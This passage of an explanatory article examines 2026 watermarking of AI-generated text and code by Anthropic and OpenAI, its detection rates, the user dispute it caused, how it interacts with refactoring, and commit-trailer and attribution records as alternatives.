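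The deployment that OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 is narrower than Anthropic's. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain would begin marking text from ChatGPT and Codex over the following weeks for eligible users in the EU, on all plans. Users elsewhere would see no change by default. API customers in any country can opt in to the watermark for certain models. OpenAI didn't name the models or explain what makes text eligible.

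Therefore, if a developer in Dublin and another in Toronto both used Codex on the same project, only the one in Dublin would get watermarked output.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published detection rates. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for subjects with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

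Because textGrain also uses the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its signal only if all five are unchanged. If the changes fall at random places and every word is one token, only $0.75^5 \approx 24\%$ of the signal is left. Clustered changes would remove less of it.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a detection rate for code, but we can make a rough guess from its figures for psychology text. An 80% detection rate at this threshold means marked passages score, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked ones. Suppose 40 of 200 tokens of code are free choices, as in the earlier calculations, and each carries as much signal as an average token of psychology text. The next table gives the resulting detection rates.

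| Text | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, as OpenAI measured it | 80% | 95% |
| Code, detector scores every token | about 4% | about 8% |
| Code, detector scores only the free tokens | about 18% | about 37% |

Real code may leave the model more freedom than this, especially if it has many comments. Still, a rate near 80% on short programs would be surprising.

OpenAI reports that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues tested textGrain's method independently, though not OpenAI's own system, and found that Meta's TextSeal2 performed about equally well. On 5,169 next-token distributions from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, they found that TextSeal2 reached 97% of the theoretical maximum signal-to-noise ratio per token for a weak watermark. A more elaborate method such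 as textGrain could therefore gain only a few percent, so switching between these methods would hardly improve detection on code.

Access to OpenAI's detector is even narrower than to Anthropic's. Researchers and expert organisations can apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. The tool reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

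These restrictions seem to conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make a means of detection available to people who may come across the output. Until common standards exist, providers may use their own detectors, as long as these work with other providers' tools. Anthropic considers its limited access consistent with its commitments under the Code. Scott Aaronson, who proposed Gumbel-max sampling while at OpenAI, told the news site EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Even a stricter reading of the guidelines wouldn't help programmers much, because source code is exempt and they can't use Article 50(2) to demand a detector that works on it.

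### The dispute of August 2026

Anthropic's announcement caused a much stronger reaction than Google's deployment had. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the complaints into four claims, which the next table lists alongside Anthropic's replies.

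| Objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| The watermark makes the output worse, especially code. | It has no practical effect on quality, and it leaves exact code alone. |
| It secretly identifies the user. | Neither the watermark nor its key holds any information about users, organisations or chats. |
| It is easy to remove and therefore useless. | Light editing probably won't remove it completely. |
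| Nobody can escape it. | A complete rewrite removes it. |

Programmers had good reason to worry about quality, since the green-list watermark broke many programs in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But Anthropic describes a method that does not change the model's probabilities. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from their tests of the open-source SynthID-Text that the complaint about quality is largely disproportionate, and that weak detection on code is mainly a problem for the provider.

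The last two objections contradict each other. Permanence seems the smaller concern for code, because routine editing already removes much of a token watermark.

404 Media objected that Anthropic treats code as having to be exact but words in prose as often interchangeable. The objection also applies to code comments, where Anthropic expects to find much of the watermark in code. If a list isn't sorted by date, a comment that says a function returns "the latest entry" instead of "the last entry" could mislead a maintainer. But ordinary random sampling can cause the same mistake, so this is more an argument against careless comments than against the watermark.

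Other critics thought Anthropic was marking too much. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude only to clean up a press release and ends up with an AI signature on it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the Act exempts text that a model has only proofread. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a lightly corrected text may contain too little of it to detect.

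In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that users were right to be upset but blamed the wrong party. He mainly blames the law, which he thinks addresses a threat that never really materialised, but he adds that Anthropic seems to have complied more broadly than necessary. He is right about that for code, at least, because Anthropic marks it worldwide and the guidelines don't require a mark on it even in the EU.

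The objection that the watermark could identify users is the hardest to settle. SynthID-Text as Google published it carries no message. But a provider could give each customer a different key, then try all the keys on code from a public or leaked repository to find which customer it came from. This would add nothing visible to the text. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and it denies that the watermark can identify anyone.

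An outside test could probably distinguish separate keys from a shared one, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that none could. A fixed key tilts a choice the same way whenever the preceding tokens are the same. In the earlier weather example, one key raised the chance of "warm" to 70% and another lowered it to 30%. If two customers each request the same completion a thousand times, with the same model and settings, and one gets "warm" about 700 times and the other about 300, they almost certainly have different keys. Similar counts would suggest a shared key, but they wouldn't prove that every customer has it. A company could reserve special keys for a few accounts, and only an audit could rule that out.

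### What it would take to check the companies' claims

Nemecek and colleagues mainly argue that outsiders can't verify either side's claims about the system in use. Tests of the open-source method, including their own, don't reveal how Anthropic has configured its version. The one exception they found is Anthropic's claim that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anybody can check this by examining the text and the token count, and the claim held up.

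To test quality by repeating Nemecek and colleagues' experiment on the deployed model, researchers would need paired outputs from it, with and without the watermark. The provider could produce these by changing little more than a configuration setting.

OpenAI has since made part of this possible, perhaps unintentionally, by letting API customers turn textGrain on or off, whereas Claude's watermark can't be turned off. Anyone with an OpenAI account could collect programs both ways and test them, assuming that the switch changes nothing else. The main obstacle is the number of programs needed. If about 60% normally pass their tests, a researcher needs roughly 38,000 programs with the watermark and as many without for an 80% chance of noticing a one-percentage-point drop, or about 4,200 of each for a three-point drop.

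Nemecek and colleagues also ask providers to disclose their settings, including whether the watermark runs in distortion-free mode, how strong it is, and whether there is an entropy cutoff and, if so, what share of each kind of output falls below it. This matters especially for code, because a provider has good reason to turn the watermark off where it might do harm and would hardly be detectable anyway. That wouldn't hurt programmers, but someone who finds no watermark in a file might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't involved, when most of the tokens were never marked.

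Disclosing the settings would do the providers little harm, since nobody could work out the key from them and people can remove a mark by paraphrasing without knowing them. OpenAI has said it will release textGrain as open source and add details to its technical report. Others could then study the method, but not necessarily the settings used in ChatGPT and Codex.

A detector's errors would be easier to study if it reported scores. With a threshold of 4, a file that scores 4.1 and one that scores 9 both count as watermarked, though renaming a single variable might bring the first below the threshold. If researchers could see the scores, they could measure how much of the watermark each kind of edit removes. A student whose program had been flagged could also see how close its score was to the threshold.

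Scores would also help people who want to remove the watermark, because they could make one change at a time and watch the number fall. A yes-or-no answer gives them much less guidance. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that providers could restrict access to scores to accredited organisations. That seems a sensible compromise, although an accused student would then depend on such an organisation for help.

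No single company can fill all the gaps in watermarking. Nobody has the authority to audit how providers manage their keys, and researchers haven't agreed on a standard test of a watermark's quality and error rates. There is also no common way to check one text with several providers' detectors. Programmers will notice this last gap first, because one source file can easily contain lines from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Checking where the file came from would require access to three separate detectors.

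## What watermarking means for refactoring

Many programmers who objected to Claude's watermark in August 2026 worried that it would spoil work that has to be exact. Refactoring is a good test of that worry because most of the correct output is code that already exists.

A developer who asks for a refactoring usually wants the program to behave as it did before, the new code to use the project's own names and style, and the diff (the lines added and removed) to be as small as possible so that a reviewer can check it. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) describes how developers often mix refactoring with changes to what the program does, which leaves the reviewer to work out which is which. Some developers also want the same request to give the same result twice, for example when a script sends the same instruction for 200 files.

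A model can meet some of these wishes but not others. It can keep the behaviour but rename every variable. It can also return the file untouched, which gives the smallest possible diff, but *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* points out that this isn't the refactoring the developer asked for.

### Extracting a helper from a 30-line function

This function prepares an invoice. The nine lines from `price = item.price * item.quantity` to `price = 0` calculate the price of one item, and a developer asks a model to move them into a separate function.

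```python
def build_invoice(customer, items, today):
    lines = []
    subtotal = 0
    for item in items:
        price = item.price * item.quantity
        if item.quantity >= 100:
            price = price * 0.90
        elif item.quantity >= 10:
            price = price * 0.95
        if item.on_sale:
            price = price - item.rebate
        if price < 0:
            price = 0
        lines.append((item.name, price))
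        subtotal += price
    if customer.tax_exempt:
        tax = 0
    else:
        tax = subtotal * 0.2
    total = subtotal + tax
    if customer.country == "IE":
        due = today + timedelta(days=30)
    else:
        due = today + timedelta(days=14)
    return {
        "lines": lines,
        "tax": tax,
        "total": total,
        "due": due,
    }
```

The model should return this helper, two blank lines, and the old function with `price = line_price(item)` in place of the nine lines:

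```python
def line_price(item):
    price = item.price * item.quantity
    if item.quantity >= 100:
        price = price * 0.90
    elif item.quantity >= 10:
        price = price * 0.95
    if item.on_sale:
        price = price - item.rebate
    if price < 0:
        price = 0
    return price
```

The complete answer has 206 tokens, counting each name, number, text string, symbol and line break as one and ignoring indentation.

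| Kind of token | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the old function | 187 | The nine moved lines, and everything in `build_invoice` except the new call |
| Forced by syntax or by the rest of the program | 16 | `def`, the brackets, `return`, the parameter `item`, the second `line_price` |
| Fixed by convention | 2 | The two blank lines between functions |
| Free | 1 | `line_price`, where it first appears |

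The parameter has to be `item` because the copied lines use that name, and the result has to be assigned to `price` because the next two lines of the loop read it. Only the helper's name can be chosen, and it must not clash with a name already in the file. If the file already had a function called `line_price`, for example, the later definition would replace the earlier one.

If a model is equally likely to choose any of four names, choosing one with Gumbel-max sampling raises the expected score by about 1.08, while the score of 206 unmarked tokens has a standard deviation of about 14. A detector that scored every token would need roughly 2,800 such refactorings before the signal reached four standard deviations. If it could score only the token the model was free to choose in each answer, 14 refactorings would be enough. In practice, it can't identify that token from the finished file, because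 a name like `subtotal` looks just as freely chosen even though the refactoring model only copied it.

Sander and colleagues detected their TextSeal2 watermark in 55% of answers to MBPP problems at 256 tokens. The model wrote those programs itself, so the figure is a poor guide to refactorings of similar length. Refactoring is more like lightly correcting prose, which Anthropic says may leave too little of the watermark to detect. A translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word, so porting `build_invoice` to Go would probably leave more room for a mark than extracting a helper from it.

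If the developer names the helper in the request, the model has no tokens left to choose freely. Only one answer is then correct, so any change a token watermark makes to it is an error. A model that adds a docstring, type hints or a comment creates more places for a mark, but also makes the diff longer than the developer wanted.

The 187 copied tokens matter for correctness. Suppose the model copies each correctly with a probability of 99.99%, and each has only one wrong alternative. It then makes at least one copying mistake in about 1.9% of answers. A green-list watermark with a bonus of 2 raises this to about 4.4%, averaged over keys, whereas a distortion-free watermark, the kind Anthropic and OpenAI describe, leaves it at 1.9%.

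If the old function already carried a watermark, the extraction also damages that watermark. The nine lines move from inside a loop to the top level of a function, so each loses four spaces of indentation but is otherwise unchanged. If a line's indentation counts as one token, a method that uses the four preceding tokens as context has a changed context for the first four tokens of every line. As a result, only 26 of the 62 tokens in the moved lines keep their old signal.

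### A rewriting watermark changes what the developer asked to keep

A rewriting watermark isn't limited to the model's free choices. It could turn the helper into this:

```python
def line_price(item):
    linePrice = item.price * item.quantity
    if 100 <= item.quantity:
        linePrice *= 0.90
    elif 10 <= item.quantity:
        linePrice *= 0.95
    if item.on_sale:
        linePrice -= item.rebate
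    if 0 > linePrice:
        linePrice = 0
    return linePrice
```

For ordinary numbers the result is the same, though such changes always carry some risk. But eight of the nine copied lines are now different. Git, the version control system most projects use, has an option that colours moved lines, even if their indentation has changed. A reviewer can use it on the plain extraction to skip the nine lines and read only the new header, the `return` and the call, but has to check the arithmetic again in the marked version. The name `linePrice` also breaks the usual Python style, which the rest of the file follows.

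A long payload makes this worse. The 24-bit scheme in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* typically needs about 42 lines, and the refactored code has only 35. The code might not hold the message even if the tool used every available place, including those in `build_invoice` that the developer never mentioned.

Refactoring can also remove a watermark. To test whether that scheme's mark would survive, other language models were asked to refactor marked files. The mark survived in 32.8% of the files that GPT-3.5 rewrote, which the paper attributes to incomplete refactoring, since the model often left several variable names unchanged.

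### Getting the same answer twice

At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text have no random choice to use, so the output is the same as without a watermark. A green list can still change the output. If `line_price` has a probability of 40% and `item_price` 35%, an unmarked greedy run always writes `line_price`. A key that puts `item_price` on the green list but not `line_price` makes the model write `item_price` every time, so the marked output is different but just as repeatable.

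(Hosted models don't always repeat themselves exactly even at a temperature of zero. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how the server groups requests, sometimes tip a close choice.)

A "distortion-free" watermark doesn't change how likely each answer is, but at higher temperatures it can change which answer a particular run gives. In the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, about 70% of the programs changed when the watermark was on, even though the random seed was the same. A team that compares a model's new refactorings with stored ones should therefore expect differences when a provider turns its watermark on, even if the new versions are no worse.

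A fixed key can also make repeated answers more alike, because it biases a choice in the same direction each time. The next table shows this effect for places where the model has two equally likely names, assuming the same prompt and key in both runs. The last column is for a larger refactoring with ten such places.

| Method | Two runs agree at one place | Two runs agree at all ten |
|---|---|---|
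| No watermark | 50% | 0.1% |
| One tournament layer | 56% | 0.3% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 65% | 1.2% |
| A key that uses half of the entropy | 80% | 11% |
| Plain Gumbel-max | 100% | 100% |

SynthID-Text normally uses many layers, so its figures would be closer to the bottom row. Most users don't want near-identical answers, but someone who wants the same refactoring across 200 files would.

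That developer still shouldn't rely on the key to get the same edit again. Nemecek and colleagues note that implementations vary the seed to keep answers diverse, and a provider can change its key or its model at any time. The tokens before each choice also differ from file to file. Saving the edit is the only dependable way to repeat it.

### No experiment on refactoring itself

No published study seems to have compared a model's responses to the same refactoring requests with and without a watermark. Researchers mostly treat refactoring as an attack on a watermark already in the code. *SynMark* lists it among the edits an adversary might make, along with renaming and adding dead code. Javidnia and colleagues had two other models refactor marked programs into alternative versions, and the AUROC of the plain green-list watermark fell by 14% to 17%. These results measure detection after refactoring,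 so they don't show whether a watermark makes the refactoring itself worse.

The closest evidence on refactoring comes from *PromptMark* and from Fernandez and colleagues' rephrasing tests. In both, a model rewrote existing code to watermark it, but had no instructions to keep the diff small or preserve the original names.

An experiment would need to account for how often models fail at refactoring anyway, as they did in Dristi and Dwyer's tests. In *REFINE* (2026), a system of several cooperating AI agents, three language models produced 450 refactorings each, and only 57.1% passed a check that critical assertions were still present. An assertion stops the program if a condition doesn't hold, so a missing one can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The figure was identical for all three models, which suggests that it depended more on the programs or the check than on the models. Most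 of the other checks passed at high rates.

Researchers could run the experiment through OpenAI's API, where customers can switch textGrain on or off. They could count changed lines, changed names and changes in behaviour. Reading the diffs wouldn't be enough, because a refactoring's effect may depend on code elsewhere, such as a second `line_price` further down the file. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) warns that, for this reason, neither models nor people can always judge a refactoring from the diff alone.

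### What each alternative gives up

A provider could leave low-entropy tokens unmarked. With a green list, this would protect nearly all the copied code in the invoice example from extra mistakes. A distortion-free method adds no extra mistakes on average, so skipping these tokens would mainly offer reassurance. A detector that had to identify the same tokens again would ideally have the original file, because that file made the copied tokens predictable.

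Marking only comments would leave almost everything that affects behaviour untouched. But the model added no comments to the invoice code, so there would be nothing to mark. A provider that wanted a detectable signal would have a reason to prefer models that add more comments, which developers don't want from a refactoring.

Letting developers turn the watermark off, as OpenAI does for API customers but Anthropic doesn't, suits them best but loses the most evidence. Anyone who wanted to hide a model's involvement would turn it off, so a missing watermark would be even weaker evidence than it is now that no model was involved. For refactoring the loss is small, because an extraction like the one above is practically undetectable anyway.

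This question doesn't arise with rule-based refactoring tools. The developer selects the nine lines and types a name, and the tool works out the parameter and the return value and moves the code. It doesn't miscopy a number, and it gives the same result each time. These tools also have faults, as Oliveira and colleagues showed with Rope, and they offer only a fixed set of operations. They can't judge whether a function is too long or suggest a good name.

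A model can write just a short command with the line numbers and the name `line_price`, and leave the copying to the refactoring tool. This seems the best arrangement for anyone who needs exact refactoring, whether or not the provider watermarks its output. This approach leaves almost no mark in the file, so a team that wants to track the model's involvement has to record it elsewhere.

### Records outside the code

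The simplest record is a commit trailer, a line such as `Assisted-by: LLM` at the end of the message that accompanies a code change. It doesn't change the program, and it works equally well however many free tokens the code has.

The Linux kernel has the best-known policy. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces it to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for written rules. The maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy, an AI agent must not add the `Signed-off-by` line, which contributors use to certify that they may submit the code. Only a person can add it, after reviewing everything the model wrote.

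The trailer originally named the model and its version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use to maintainers. Corbet (2026), who posted the change as *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, hesitated to apply it without a consensus and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before accepting patches. The policy now uses the shorter form. It still lets contributors name specialised tools such as Coccinelle, which applies rule-based changes to C code.

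In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version that also records what the model did, such as `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Adding `refactor` to those brackets would be more useful to a reviewer than a model's name, because the reviewer would then know that the program's behaviour should not change.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, by contrast requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids trailers that credit an AI tool, according to an LWN.net report quoted in a reply from an earlier round of the kernel discussion. The person who wrote the reply also wanted reviewers to see the information, but didn't want it in the permanent history. That is enough for a reviewer deciding how carefully to read a patch, but much less convenient for somebody who finds a fault three years later and wants to know which other changes came from a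 model.

A trailer covers a whole commit, but Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording who wrote individual lines. For each range of lines, it can store whether a person, a model or both wrote them, which model it was, and a link to the conversation. The consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams in April and puts the format in its "Assess" category (Thoughtworks, *Agent Trace*, 2026).

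Refactoring causes problems for such a format. A tool determines who wrote a line by using Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looking up the record for that commit. In the invoice example, this would normally be the refactoring commit for all eleven lines of the helper. If the record attributes the whole range to the model, nine lines that a person wrote will count as AI code. After a few refactorings like this, a project could appear to be mostly written by a model that had only moved code around.

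The format offers two partial remedies. A tool can record the header and the `return` separately from the copied lines, if it detects that they are copies. It can also store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to recognise code that has moved. But an exact hash changes with the indentation, so it would fail here unless the tool ignored leading spaces. Cursor leaves open where to store the records and how to handle rebasing, which rewrites a project's history.

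The open-source tool agentdiff builds on this format and signs each record cryptographically. It gives each record its own identifier, so the record survives when developers combine or rewrite commits, though its line numbers may no longer match the new version of the file.

A signature shows that a record comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the record is complete. A developer who copies a refactored function from a chat window, or runs a model on another computer, leaves nothing for the tool to sign. Trailers and attribution records therefore work for people who are willing to disclose their use of AI, and for refactoring they give a reviewer far more information than a watermark could. If a developer hides that use, the remaining evidence is weak: a watermark with one free name in 206 tokens, or a stylistic detector like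 Xu and colleagues', which caught 31% of refactored files.
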